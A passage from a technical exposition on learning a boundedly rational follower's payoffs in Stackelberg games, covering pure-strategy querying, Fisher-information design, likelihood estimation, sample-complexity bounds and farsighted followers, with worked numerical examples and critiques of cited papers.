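$$\sum_t\Big[\ln\sum_j \exp z_j(t)-\sum_j y_j(t)\,z_j(t)\Big],\qquad z_j(t)=\lambda\sum_i x_i(t)\,v_{ij}$$

The function is convex in z and reaches its minimum where the predicted probabilities equal the observed ones. This form is useful later because it also works with frequencies from a limited number of rounds.

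The strategies' linear independence matters as much as their number. Suppose the leader plays only (0.5, 0.5). The true payoffs then predict the same responses as the rows (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.3), because follower action 1 has an expected payoff of 0.45 in both cases. The leader couldn't tell the two sets of payoffs apart even after a million rounds. But if she played only leader action 1, the follower would choose follower action 1 in 84% of rounds with the true payoffs and in 90% with the others. The same ambiguity arises whenever the strategies don't span all m dimensions. There are then numbers $w_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i x_i(t)w_i=0$ for every strategy played, and adding them to any one column of V doesn't change the follower's response probabilities under those strategies.

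With two leader actions, any two different strategies are linearly independent. With three, the strategies (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) are not, because the log-odds under the last are the average of those under the other two. None of these strategies uses the third leader action, so the third row of V does not affect the follower's choices.

*Actions Speak What You Want* points out that data from a single leader policy can fail to reveal how the follower would respond to another, even if every action appears in the data. For example, a shop that has always mixed its two price lists in the same proportions may have years of sales records and still not know how customers would respond to either list alone.

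### Similar strategies magnify errors

Two strategies can be independent and still be a poor choice. Under (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), the log-odds of the follower's action 1 against action 3 are 1.4 and 1.0. Solving the two equations gives the log-odds for each row:

$$5(1.4)-4(1.0)=3,\qquad -5(1.4)+6(1.0)=-1$$

These are correct. But suppose the leader estimates the log-odds from a sample and gets 1.5 and 0.9. Her results are then 3.9 and −2.1, so errors of 0.1 have grown to 0.9 and 1.1. After dividing by λ, she thinks action 1 is worth 0.78 more than action 3 against leader action 1, when the true figure is 0.6.

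The trouble comes from extrapolation. If the leader plays action 1 with probability q, these log-odds are 4q − 1, which is a straight line. She has measured the line at 0.5 and 0.6 and must extend it to 0 and 1, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error at the ends. For strategies that play leader action 1 with probabilities q and r, errors can grow by a factor of up to

$$\frac{2-q-r}{|q-r|}\ \text{in row 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{q+r}{|q-r|}\ \text{in row 2}$$

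| Strategies | Largest factor, row 1 | Largest factor, row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) | 9 | 11 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.5) | 99 | 101 |

These are worst cases, in which the two errors have opposite signs. The mixtures also have an advantage, because the follower's rare actions turn up more often against them. Even so, the leader would need about 15 times as many rounds with (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) as with the pure strategies to learn the difference between actions 1 and 3 equally well in the first row, and about 37 times as many in the second.

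Pure strategies have the smallest possible worst-case factor. Each row of X sums to 1, so each row of its inverse does too. The largest factor for a row is the sum of the absolute values in that row of the inverse, which must therefore be at least 1. With pure strategies, X is the identity matrix, so the sum is exactly 1. Wu and colleagues' bound on the recovery error also contains the inverse of X. For strategies in general, this bound can grow without limit, but for pure strategies it is proportional to ε/λ, where ε is the relative error in the follower's probabilities.

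### PURE

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure they call PURE. The leader plays each of her m actions on its own for many rounds, counts the follower's responses, and solves for the payoffs. For the small game, this is the row-by-row calculation from the previous section, with frequencies in place of probabilities.

Playing pure strategies also has practical advantages. A follower may misjudge a mixture, as a poacher might after watching only a few weeks of patrols. If the leader played (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) but the follower took both for an even split, the leader would see log-odds of 1 each time and conclude that they were 1 in both rows, instead of 3 and −1. A pure strategy leaves less room for such mistakes. Wu and colleagues also point out that an online platform or a government may be unable, or not allowed, to keep changing its prices or policies. With PURE, it needs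 only m prices or policies and can observe how a whole population responds to each.

Data from only m strategies can't test the model, because some payoff matrix will fit the m observed distributions exactly, whatever rule the follower uses. In the small game, a few rounds of (0.5, 0.5) would provide a check. If the model holds, the log-odds of action 1 against action 3 should then be 1, halfway between 3 and −1.

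### PURE-Exp

PURE works badly when the follower is nearly rational, because he almost never takes his worse actions. For such cases Wu and colleagues propose PURE-Exp, which adds exploration:

1. The leader starts with a list of her m pure strategies and an empty count of responses for each.
2. She plays the i-th strategy on the list for one round and adds the follower's response to its count.
3. If the responses to that strategy are concentrated on a single action, she draws a mixed strategy at random and replaces the i-th strategy with an equal blend of the random one and her pure action i. She also sets its count back to zero.
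4. She moves on to the next strategy, returning to the top of the list after the last.
5. When the rounds run out, she solves for the payoffs using the strategies then on the list and their counts.

Suppose that λ = 16 and the leader replaces her pure action 1. If the random draw is (0.2, 0.8), the new strategy is (0.6, 0.4). The follower now plays action 3 about once in 114 rounds instead of once in 15,000. The leader has to extrapolate a little to recover the first row, which magnifies errors by a factor of up to 2.3. Even so, she needs only about a twenty-fourth as many rounds to learn the payoff difference between actions 1 and 3 in that row.

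The blend keeps the strategies independent. Each puts more than half its weight on its own leader action, unless the random draw leaves that action out, and any m strategies with this property are independent. But independent strategies can still be too similar. In the small game, replacing the two pure strategies with (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) would magnify errors up to tenfold.

Wu and colleagues don't specify how concentrated the follower's responses must be before the leader replaces a strategy. After a single round they always fall on one action, so a sensible version of the procedure needs a minimum count before it allows a replacement. Resetting the count also discards valid observations, which the leader could keep by including the old strategy as an extra one in the cross-entropy problem.

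### Fisher information

The leader can calculate in advance how much she should expect to learn from each strategy, instead of waiting to discover that one is bad and replacing it at random. Fisher information measures how much she can learn about an unknown parameter from one observation. It is the average squared slope of the observation's log-probability as the parameter changes, so it is high when a small change in a payoff would noticeably change the follower's behaviour. With many observations, the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information.

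If the leader plays her pure action i and already knows the other payoffs, one round gives her information about $v_{ij}$ equal to

$$\lambda^2\,y_j(1-y_j)$$

For the follower's action 3 against leader action 1, this is about 1.0 when λ = 5 but only 0.017 when λ = 16. She would need 58 times as many rounds with the more rational follower to reach the same precision.

With several unknown parameters the information is a matrix, and the leader needs some way of reducing it to a single number. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* considers three criteria: the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the determinant, and the smallest eigenvalue. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for the parameters. A larger smallest eigenvalue means less uncertainty in the direction that the data determine worst. Here is how they rank two possible queries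 about a pair of parameters:

| | Query with information 10 and 0.1 | Query with information 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 10.1 | 4 |
| Determinant | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total variance of the estimates | 10.1 | 1 |

The first query has the larger trace, although it leaves one parameter almost unknown. The paper calls maximising the trace A-optimality and describes it as equivalent to minimising the total variance. That is a mistake, because the total variance is the trace of the inverse matrix, which is what A-optimality normally minimises. The second query is better by both the determinant (D-optimality) and the smallest eigenvalue (E-optimality).

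The leader can't calculate exactly how informative an action will be, because that depends on the payoffs she is trying to learn. In each round she therefore plays the action that would be most informative if her current estimate were correct, and observes the follower's response. She then updates the estimate by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make all the responses so far most probable.

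### What the theorems guarantee

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* studies a continuous game in which the follower's cost function has a known form but unknown parameters. The parameter estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true values as the number of rounds grows. If one leader action is the most informative for the true parameters, the leader's choices converge to it. After T rounds, the estimation error multiplied by √T is then approximately normal, with mean zero and covariance equal to the inverse of the information matrix at that action, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the typical error.

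Most of the assumptions are technical. The set of possible parameters must be bounded, closed and convex, with the true values in its interior, and the probabilities must be smooth with finite moments. A much stronger assumption is that any single leader action is enough to distinguish the true parameters from all others. In the paper's main example, the costs are quadratic and the follower's response is normally distributed around his best action. This example satisfies the assumption because the spread of the response depends on the unknown parameters and alone identifies them, whatever the leader does.

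A game with a payoff table doesn't satisfy this condition, because no single strategy reveals more than n − 1 of the m(n − 1) payoff differences. The determinant and the smallest eigenvalue are therefore zero for every strategy, so neither can rank them. The trace can, but it ranks them poorly. With λ = 5 and the small game's true payoffs (action 3 at zero), the trace is 7.6 for leader action 2, 5.8 for leader action 1 and 6.1 for an even mixture. No strategy has a higher trace than leader action 2, so a leader maximising the trace would always play that action and learn nothing about the first row.

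She can repair the method by choosing the query that, when its information is added to what she already has, most increases the determinant of the total. This restores the rank condition, since the determinant stays at zero until she has played m independent strategies. PURE is close to optimal for a fairly noisy follower, but it wastes rounds when the follower is nearly rational. For the small game with λ = 5, the best pair by this measure is about (0.83, 0.17) and (0, 1), and it needs only 5% fewer rounds than the pure strategies. With λ = 16, the best pair is about (0.55, 0.45) and (0.21, 0.79), and one round with it gives about as much information as eight with the pure strategies.

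The paper's consistency proof also has a gap. It uses a law of large numbers for independent observations, but each query depends on the earlier responses. Martingale methods can handle this dependence, and the guarantees in *Actions Speak What You Want* use them, so the result is probably sound under suitable conditions.

The simulations use the quadratic game. The leader chooses two numbers between 10 and 100, the follower has three unknown parameters with true values of 20, 10 and 30, and λ is 1. In 50 runs of 20 rounds each, the estimates clustered around the true values, and under all three criteria they varied less than when the leader chose her actions uniformly at random. Part of this advantage comes from playing larger numbers. The follower's average response is proportional to the size of the leader's action while his noise stays the same, so she learns more from larger actions.

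### Choosing between a few candidates

If the leader only needs to identify the follower from a short list of candidates, she may need fewer than m strategies, as long as the candidates would behave differently under those she plays. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*. In one game, the leader steers three rovers and the follower pursues one of them. In the other, a driving assistant suggests a path to a driver who tends to go slower than suggested, at the suggested speed, or faster.

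The leader predicts the follower's path under each hypothesis and chooses her own movements to make the two most similar predictions as different as possible, relative to the noise. In the pursuit game, she sends the rovers in different directions. She then updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. In the median of 100 simulations, she identified the right hypothesis faster than with random movements. The improvement was several orders of magnitude in the pursuit game, but in the driving game it became clear only after the first six seconds, partly because the road limited what she could suggest. Ward and colleagues don't allow for a follower who deliberately misleads her, though someone who knows he is being studied might well try to.

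### When learning costs the leader something

So far the leader has chosen strategies only for the information they provide. But queries are also real rounds of the game, and some can earn her much less than others. In the earlier example with leader payoffs of 100 and −99, action 2 earns the leader 75 less per round than action 1 against a follower with λ = 5. With PURE, she plays action 2, and takes this loss, in half of the rounds.

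In this example, the leader loses less in total by playing action 2 outright in a few rounds than by mixing it with action 1 over many. If she plays action 2 with probability w, her loss per round is proportional to w, but the information she gains about the second row is proportional to w². (She can learn the first row without loss by playing action 1.) At w = 0.5, she loses half as much per round but needs four times as many rounds to get the same information, so her total loss doubles.

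In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, the leader weighs cost against information in every round. She chooses the action u that minimises

$$\bar J(u\mid\hat\theta)-w_t\,H(u\mid\hat\theta)$$

where $\bar J$ is her expected cost if the current estimate $\hat\theta$ is right, H is one of the three information criteria, and $w_t$ is the weight on information in round t. The weight must shrink to zero over time, so that she eventually stops paying to learn. The suggested form is

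$$w_t=\frac{\mu_t}{1+\exp(-\alpha(d_t-\eta))}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between her last two estimates. With a large α, this works like a switch. The weight is close to $\mu_t$ while the estimates are still moving by more than η, and close to zero once they move less. The factor $\mu_t$ also declines with time. In the simulations it is 40 million divided by t, with α = 1,000 and η = 2.

These simulations use the same quadratic game, with 300 runs of 100 rounds and the smallest-eigenvalue criterion. Larger actions are more informative but raise the leader's expected cost, so learning conflicts with keeping cost low. For comparison, a second leader minimises her estimated cost each round and ignores information. In the early rounds, the exploring leader's actions were closer to the equilibrium by the best run, the median and the interquartile range. At round 20 her parameter estimates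 also varied much less. The gap later closed, and both leaders ended up near the equilibrium with some random variation.

In theory, too, the exploring leader's estimates converge to the truth and, in quadratic games, her actions converge to the equilibrium. The proof of the second result uses the point where the slope of her expected cost is zero. With these cost functions, that point is u = 0 whatever the follower's parameters, which is outside the simulated range of 10 to 100. The simulated equilibrium is on the edge of the range, a case the proof doesn't cover, although continuity suggests the result still holds. There is no guarantee for any finite number of rounds.

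Ignoring information did little lasting harm in these simulations because every action revealed all the parameters. In a game with a payoff table, the leader could get stuck with a wrong estimate. Suppose her estimate for the small game is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.3), which makes (0.5, 0.5) her best commitment according to that estimate. She plays it, and the follower responds as she predicted, so she never finds out that the estimate is wrong. The switch in $w_t$ makes this worse, since her estimates stop moving and the weight on information drops to zero when she most needs to explore.

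*Actions Speak What You Want* offers a rule that avoids this problem. The leader adds a bonus to each strategy's estimated payoff and plays the strategy with the highest total. The bonus grows with her remaining uncertainty about the follower's response, so it is large for strategies unlike those she has played and shrinks as she tries them. When payoffs are linear and the follower considers only the current step, her total loss compared with always playing the best strategy grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round tends to zero. The bound also contains a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds but exponentially with the follower's rationality parameter, so the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful against a nearly rational follower.

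## Estimating the payoffs from observed choices

A leader who sees one action per round has counts of the follower's actions instead of their probabilities. She needs a way to estimate the follower's payoffs from these counts and to judge how far to trust the estimate.

### The likelihood programme

Suppose that the leader plays the strategy x(t) for $N_t$ rounds, and that the follower picks action j in a share $f_j(t)$ of them. The likelihood of a payoff matrix V is the probability that a follower with those payoffs would have made exactly these choices. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the V that makes this probability largest. Taking logarithms, inserting the logit rule and reversing the sign gives a function to minimise:

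$$\sum_t N_t\Big[\ln\sum_k \exp z_k(t)-\sum_j f_j(t)\,z_j(t)\Big],\qquad z_j(t)=\lambda\sum_i x_i(t)\,v_{ij}$$

This is the cross-entropy from before, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities and each strategy weighted by the number of rounds in which the leader played it. Wu and colleagues leave out the weights. This makes no difference if the leader plays only m independent strategies, because each bracket can then reach its own minimum. If she plays more, she should keep the weights. Otherwise a strategy she tried ten times would influence the estimate as much as one she tried ten thousand times.

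The function is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The second term in the bracket is linear, so only the first can bend. If the values z move in some direction w, the first term has the second derivative

$$\sum_k y_k w_k^2-\Big(\sum_k y_k w_k\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of w when the follower draws his action with probabilities y. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if w is the same for every action. Since z is a linear function of V, the whole sum is also convex in V. If the strategies span all m dimensions, the only flat directions are the row shifts.

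Convexity guarantees that a good solver will find the best fit, but the problem can still be too big for the solver. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues spread a million rounds over up to a million random strategies. With 100,000 or more strategies, they had to replace their solver with gradient descent, which gave much worse estimates.

At the minimum, the slope with respect to every payoff is zero, which means that for every i and j

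$$\sum_t N_t\,x_i(t)\,\big[f_j(t)-y_j(x(t))\big]=0$$

If the leader plays only pure strategies, the equations for row i contain only the rounds in which she played action i, so the predicted probabilities must equal the observed frequencies. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of times the follower answered her action i with his action j. Then

$$\hat v_{ij}-\hat v_{in}=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{N_{ij}}{N_{in}}$$

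and she needs nothing more than a calculator.

### From counts to payoffs

In the small game with λ = 5, suppose that the leader plays each of her actions for 100 rounds. With the follower's action 3 as the reference, she gets:

| | Counts | Estimated payoffs | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader action 1 | 84, 12, 4 | 0.609, 0.220, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
| Leader action 2 | 9, 67, 24 | −0.196, 0.205, 0 | −0.2, 0.2, 0 |

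The first estimate, for example, is ln(84/4)/5. The results look excellent, but these counts are almost exactly the ones to expect on average, and most samples would be less kind. The standard error of an estimated difference between actions j and k after N rounds is about

$$\frac1\lambda\sqrt{\frac1N\Big(\frac1{y_j}+\frac1{y_k}\Big)}$$

This is 0.10 for actions 1 and 3 in the first row, and nearly all of it comes from action 3, which the follower takes in only 4.2% of rounds. It is 0.05 for actions 2 and 3 in the second row, which are both fairly common.

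If the follower had taken action 3 twice instead of four times, and action 1 in the other two rounds, the first row would have been (0.752, 0.358, 0). As before, an error in the reference count moves both of the other estimates together, here by about ln(2)/5, or 0.14. The follower takes action 3 at most twice in about one out of five such experiments.

The leader can estimate an imprecise row more precisely by using data from other strategies. Suppose she also plays an even mixture for 100 rounds and sees the follower choose the three actions 42, 42 and 16 times. The likelihood programme then has no closed-form solution, but a solver estimates the two rows as (0.60, 0.20, 0) and (−0.20, 0.20, 0). The standard error for actions 1 and 3 in the first row falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

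A zero count is a more serious problem. If the first row had been 88, 12 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, and the likelihood would have no maximum because it keeps rising as the payoff of action 3 falls. If the leader restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1, the best fit is (1, 0.60, 0), with actions 1 and 3 at the limits. Wu and colleagues note that if all the responses to a strategy fall on a single action, inverting the logit rule gives no information about the payoffs.

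The common remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count. This is equivalent to starting with a prior belief that the payoffs in a row are equal. Here is what it does to the first row:

| Added to each count | Counts 84, 12, 4 | Counts 88, 12, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.609, 0.220, 0 | No finite estimate |
| 0.5 | 0.587, 0.204, 0 | 1.035, 0.644, 0 |
| 1 | 0.567, 0.191, 0 | 0.898, 0.513, 0 |

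Adding one half to the counts removes most of the bias in the raw formula. The logarithm of a small count is on average lower than the logarithm of its mean, so the raw formula overstates the gap between common and rare actions, here by about 0.02. But for the row with a zero, the estimate depends largely on the number the leader chose to add.

When the follower is nearly rational, smoothing can hide that the leader has learned almost nothing. At λ = 16, he will most likely choose action 1 in all of the first 100 rounds. Adding one to each count then gives an estimated payoff gap of ln(101)/16, or 0.29, between actions 1 and 3. If action 3 still hasn't appeared after 1,000 rounds, the estimate is about 0.43. The true gap is 0.6 in both cases, and the estimate rises only because the sample is larger.

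Instead of a single estimate, the leader can keep every payoff matrix whose log-likelihood is within some margin β of the best one. For a single payoff difference, β = 1.92 gives the usual 95% confidence interval. With counts of 84, 12 and 4, the interval for the payoff gap between actions 1 and 3 is 0.43 to 0.85. It extends further above the estimate than below it because rare actions leave the upper end poorly determined. In the example with λ = 16, where the follower chose action 1 in all 100 rounds, the interval starts at 0.25 and has no upper limit. Unlike the smoothed figure of 0.29, this shows that the leader has only a lower bound.

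### How many rounds are enough

Wu and colleagues prove a general guarantee, their Theorem 2. The leader wants a logit distance (the average payoff error after removing row shifts) of ε/λ, and she accepts a probability δ of failure. With pure strategies, the number of queries she needs is of the order

$$\frac{m\,\ln(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action under the strategies played.

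The proof has two steps, and each factor comes from one of them. First, the leader estimates every choice probability to within a relative error of ε. After N rounds of one strategy, she has seen the rarest action about Nρ times, which gives a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N\rho}$. She therefore needs about $1/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$ rounds to reduce the error to ε. She repeats this for each of her m strategies, which gives the factor m. All mn estimates must be accurate at once, so each must fail with probability much less than δ. Because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, this adds only the logarithmic factor.

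Second, she converts probabilities into payoffs. A relative error of ε in a probability causes an error of about ε in its logarithm, and dividing by λ gives a payoff error of about ε/λ.

The theorem states only an order of magnitude, but a standard inequality for the first step (the Chernoff bound) supplies a constant. It is enough to play each strategy for

$$\frac{3\ln(2mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

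rounds. For the small game with λ = 5, ρ is 0.042. An average error of 0.02 means ε = 0.1, and with δ = 0.05 the formula asks for about 39,000 rounds of each leader action. That is cautious. After so many rounds, the standard error for actions 1 and 3 in the first row would be 0.005.

Wu and colleagues also give a lower bound, so they state the theorem as tight. They construct a set of distributions that are almost identical, except that a different rare action is slightly more common in each. Telling these apart takes about as many rounds as the upper bound allows. This shows how hard it is to estimate every probability accurately, but it doesn't carry over directly to the logit distance, which is an average. A leader who treated all the rare actions alike would misjudge only one payoff out of n, so her average error would be tiny. If the distributions differ in many rare actions at once,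 the lower bound for the logit distance includes the factor $1/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$ again, but it may not include the logarithm.

The experiments match the theorem less closely than Wu and colleagues suggest. With the total fixed at ten million rounds, they found that the error grows almost linearly with the number of leader actions, m, and they describe this as exactly what the theorem predicts. But in the theorem's formula, the number of rounds needed for a given error grows linearly with m, while the error for a fixed number of rounds grows with √m. They also say the error should be proportional to 1/ρ, but the formula makes it proportional to √(1/ρ).

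### The rarest action

The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of ρ. Wu and colleagues write that ρ is of order 1/n for typical boundedly rational followers, which would make the guarantee comfortably strong. With ten actions, ρ would be about 0.1.

Payoffs between 0 and 1 allow far smaller values. The worst case is a row in which one action is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1. The follower then chooses the bad action with probability

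$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{\lambda}}$$

For ten actions and λ = 7.6, the value that Wu and colleagues quote for people, this probability is 0.00006, or one round in 18,000. If that measurement should convert to λ = 15.2 instead, the probability is one round in 36 million.

The claim is still true in the narrow sense that, for a fixed λ, ρ lies between roughly $e^{-\lambda}/n$ and 1/n, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of actions grows. But the "order" notation omits a constant that may be as small as $e^{-\lambda}$, which is about 1/2,000 when λ = 7.6. In a game with ten actions on each side, an average payoff error of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the Chernoff formula requires about 108,000 rounds in total if ρ is 0.1 and 194 million if it is 0.00006.

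Randomly generated games fall between these extremes. If the payoffs of a ten-by-ten game are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of its hundred choice probabilities at λ = 7.6 is typically a few in ten thousand. Wu and colleagues measured ρ in their own random games and found that 1/ρ grows almost linearly with n and hardly depends on m. This supports the scaling, but the slope of that growth matters as much as its linearity.

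A tiny ρ is less damaging if only one action is rare. In the worst-case row above, the leader would quickly learn that nine actions are equally good. Only the tenth would remain uncertain, and it makes up a tenth of the row's average error. She should worry more if the rare action could hurt her badly, as in the earlier example where she lost 99.

### The most informative amount of noise

For a fixed payoff error, ε is proportional to λ, so a more rational follower reduces the number of rounds needed by a factor of λ² but also makes ρ smaller. An intermediate level of noise must therefore be best.

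The simplest case has two actions, one worth d more than the other, and a known λ. Write s for λd. The follower chooses the better action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, and each round carries information $\lambda^2p(1-p)$ about d. The standard error of the estimate after N rounds, as a fraction of d, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}=\frac{e^{s/2}+e^{-s/2}}{s\sqrt N}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives $(s/2)\tanh(s/2)=1$, so s ≈ 2.4. The best follower to learn from therefore picks the better action about 92% of the time.

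| λd | Better action chosen | Relative error after 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1% | 6,800 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 1.5% | 910 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 6.8% | 18,600 |

At λd = 0.5 the follower's choices are close to fifty-fifty, and the leader has to measure a slight departure from that. At λd = 8 she has to wait for his mistakes, which occur about once in 3,000 rounds. The formula assumes that she sees several of them, but after 1,000 rounds she would probably have seen none and would have no finite estimate. Minimising the bound in Theorem 2 gives nearly the same optimum, s ≈ 2.2.

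The optimum is fairly flat, so she needs at most twice the minimum number of rounds for any s between 1.1 and 4.5. This range covers payoff gaps from 0.14 to 0.59 when λ = 7.6, and from 0.07 to 0.30 when λ = 15.2. However, no single λ suits every gap in a game. In the first row of the small game, the ideal λ is 4 for the gap of 0.6 between actions 1 and 3, but 12 for the gap of 0.2 between actions 2 and 3.

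Statisticians face the same problem when they choose doses for a drug trial. Each patient either responds or doesn't, and the probability of a response follows a logistic curve. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews how to choose the doses. The information from each patient contains the same factor p(1 − p), and the best doses depend on the unknown parameters, just as the leader's best queries do. In the follower's case, λ corresponds to the dose and d to the slope of the curve.

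The optimal point usually given for such trials is different. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the best test points for a curve with slope 1 and intercept 0 as ±1.5434, where the probabilities are 82% and 18%. The experimenter in that problem has to estimate both the slope and the intercept, but the leader already knows the intercept, because a follower with two equally good actions must choose each half of the time. With one fewer unknown, she can use a more extreme point. In both problems the best point lies inside the range, whereas for an ordinary straight-line regression it would be at the ends.

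Simulations of more complicated decisions show a similar optimum. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people making a series of choices in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions each person had. When the observer knew the correct model of the person's behaviour, logit noise with a rationality parameter of 10 allowed better inferences than perfect rationality. Very noisy behaviour led to worse inferences. The value of 10 isn't comparable with 2.4 because the payoff gaps differ in size.

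Wu and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 16 in their random games. Estimates converged more slowly when λ was small and varied more in the first half of the run when it was large. Convergence also slowed when the follower's best action had a larger payoff advantage over the others. Bounded rationality therefore helps estimation only in moderation. A leader can rarely change λ, but she can mix her actions to bring the payoffs of the follower's options closer together, which is why PURE-Exp helps against a nearly rational follower.

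### Followers who plan ahead

*Actions Speak What You Want* extends the inverse problem to a follower who acts over H steps and may consider later payoffs when choosing, as a shopper buying a printer may consider the future price of ink. At each step the game is in a state that both players see and that their actions can change. The leader announces her policy for all the steps at the start, then observes the states, the actions and her own payoffs, but not the follower's payoffs.

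The follower maximises the sum of his payoffs and his entropy over all the steps, with a discount factor γ on the future. Let r(s, b) be his immediate payoff from action b in state s, averaged over the leader's announced strategy. His choices then satisfy

$$Q(s,b)=r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\frac1\lambda\ln\sum_b e^{\lambda Q(s,b)},\qquad y(b\mid s)=e^{\lambda(Q(s,b)-V(s))}$$

where s′ is the next state. He still follows the logit rule, but with Q, the total value of an action, in place of the immediate payoff. A myopic follower has γ = 0, and Q is then just r. A farsighted one has a positive γ.

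Suppose a farsighted follower with λ = 5 and γ = 1 plays the small game today and tomorrow. The leader plays action 1 today. She announces that she will play action 1 tomorrow if he chooses his action 1 or 2 today, but will switch to action 2 if he chooses his action 3. Facing leader action 1 tomorrow is worth 0.834 to him, including the entropy, and facing leader action 2 is worth 0.582. Choosing action 3 today therefore lowers his value tomorrow by 0.252, which raises the log-odds of action 1 against action 3 today from 3 to 4.26. If the leader thinks he is myopic, she will conclude that action 1 is worth 0.85 more to him than action 3 today, when the true difference is 0.6.

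#### Likelihood and confidence sets

For a myopic follower, the likelihood splits into a separate problem for each step. *Actions Speak What You Want* keeps every parameter whose log-likelihood is within β of the maximum, as in the intervals above. If payoffs are weighted sums of d known features, β must be roughly proportional to d. With that choice, with high probability the set contains the true weights, and the squared error of every weight vector in it shrinks in proportion to d/T after T rounds.

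The paper weights each direction of that error by the covariance of the features under the follower's own choice probabilities, which is the curvature of the log-likelihood. Directions that his behaviour barely reveals therefore count for little. Earlier analyses of choice data used a matrix that treats all actions as equally likely, which can worsen the guarantee by a factor that grows like exp(2λ), or about four million at λ = 7.6.

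If the follower is farsighted, the leader must learn how the states change while estimating the payoffs, because the follower's choices depend on the states he expects them to lead to. The paper's objective combines the probability of the follower's actions, the probability of the observed state changes, and the squared error in predicting the leader's own payoffs. Unlike the one-step objective, this one is generally not convex, because future payoffs enter the current log-likelihood through V with both signs. The guarantees still assume that the leader can find the optimum.

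#### Why the normalisation matters more

*Actions Speak What You Want* requires a known weighted sum of the farsighted follower's payoffs to have a known value in every row, so that his payoffs are identifiable. For example, the payoffs in each row might have to average 0.5. For a myopic follower this is a harmless normalisation, because adding a constant to every payoff in a row doesn't change his choices. The paper acknowledges that it is a real restriction for a farsighted follower, because adding a constant to the payoffs in a later state changes the value of the actions that lead there.

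The two-day game shows how the restriction can fail. Suppose the leader changes her announcement and promises to play action 1 tomorrow whatever the follower does today. His choice no longer affects tomorrow, so the log-odds of action 1 against action 3 fall by 1.26, from 4.26 back to 3. The true rows average 0.47 and 0.3. If she had shifted both to an average of 0.5, she would think that facing her action 1 was worth only 0.086 more to him than facing her action 2, and she would predict a fall of only 0.43.

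A farsighted follower therefore also reveals which of the leader's actions he would prefer, which a myopic follower never does. If the leader knows λ and γ and can vary her promises for tomorrow, she can learn this preference by comparing his behaviour today under different promises. In that case, imposing the average of 0.5 discards information that she could have used.

#### What the regret bounds promise

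*Actions Speak What You Want* gives the leader two ways to explore. With either one, if the follower is myopic and payoffs are linear, the leader's regret grows roughly with √T over T repetitions of the game. The first is the bonus rule described earlier, which uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the second, the leader searches over all policies and all payoffs in the confidence set, and plays the policy that looks best under the most favourable payoffs.

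The bonus rule is easier to compute but has a much weaker guarantee. If the follower's values are no larger than 1, its bound multiplies the √T term by about exp(4λ), which is about 10¹³ at λ = 7.6. In the bound for the search over the confidence set, the same factor multiplies only the term that grows with log T, though that term would still dominate for any number of repetitions a real leader could manage. Both bounds are upper limits, and actual losses may be far smaller.

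For a farsighted follower, the √T terms depend only polynomially on λ and H, but the logarithmic term contains a factor that grows exponentially with both. Even with this factor, the bound compares well with the negative result of Bollini and colleagues for best-responding followers of unknown types.

If the leader can't experiment and has only old records, the paper instead has her choose the policy that does best under the least favourable payoffs in the confidence set. Her loss shrinks like 1/√T if the past policies were varied enough for her to learn how the follower would respond to the optimal policy.

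#### Other approaches to multi-step behaviour

A Bayesian leader can avoid choosing a margin β. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), she commits to a policy in each episode, observes what her partner does, and updates a probability distribution over his reward function and rationality parameter. Her prior is uniform over reward functions on a simplex (non-negative and summing to 1). For the rationality parameter it is exponential, which favours noisy partners. Metropolis–Hastings sampling then draws likely combinations of the two. The rationality parameter can be estimated here only because the simplex fixes the scale of the rewards by convention.

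Liao and colleagues have since studied multi-step zero-sum games in which both players move simultaneously. They assume that both the total values and the immediate payoffs are weighted sums of known features, which lets them first recover the total values from the log-odds in each state. They then estimate how the states change and subtract the expected future value, which leaves the immediate payoffs. The first stage is a linear problem, so the method avoids the non-convex likelihood. A leader who kept changing her policy couldn't pool her data as easily, because the follower's total values change with every policy she announces.

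For one-step games, Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error of the recovered payoff matrix falls in proportion to

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

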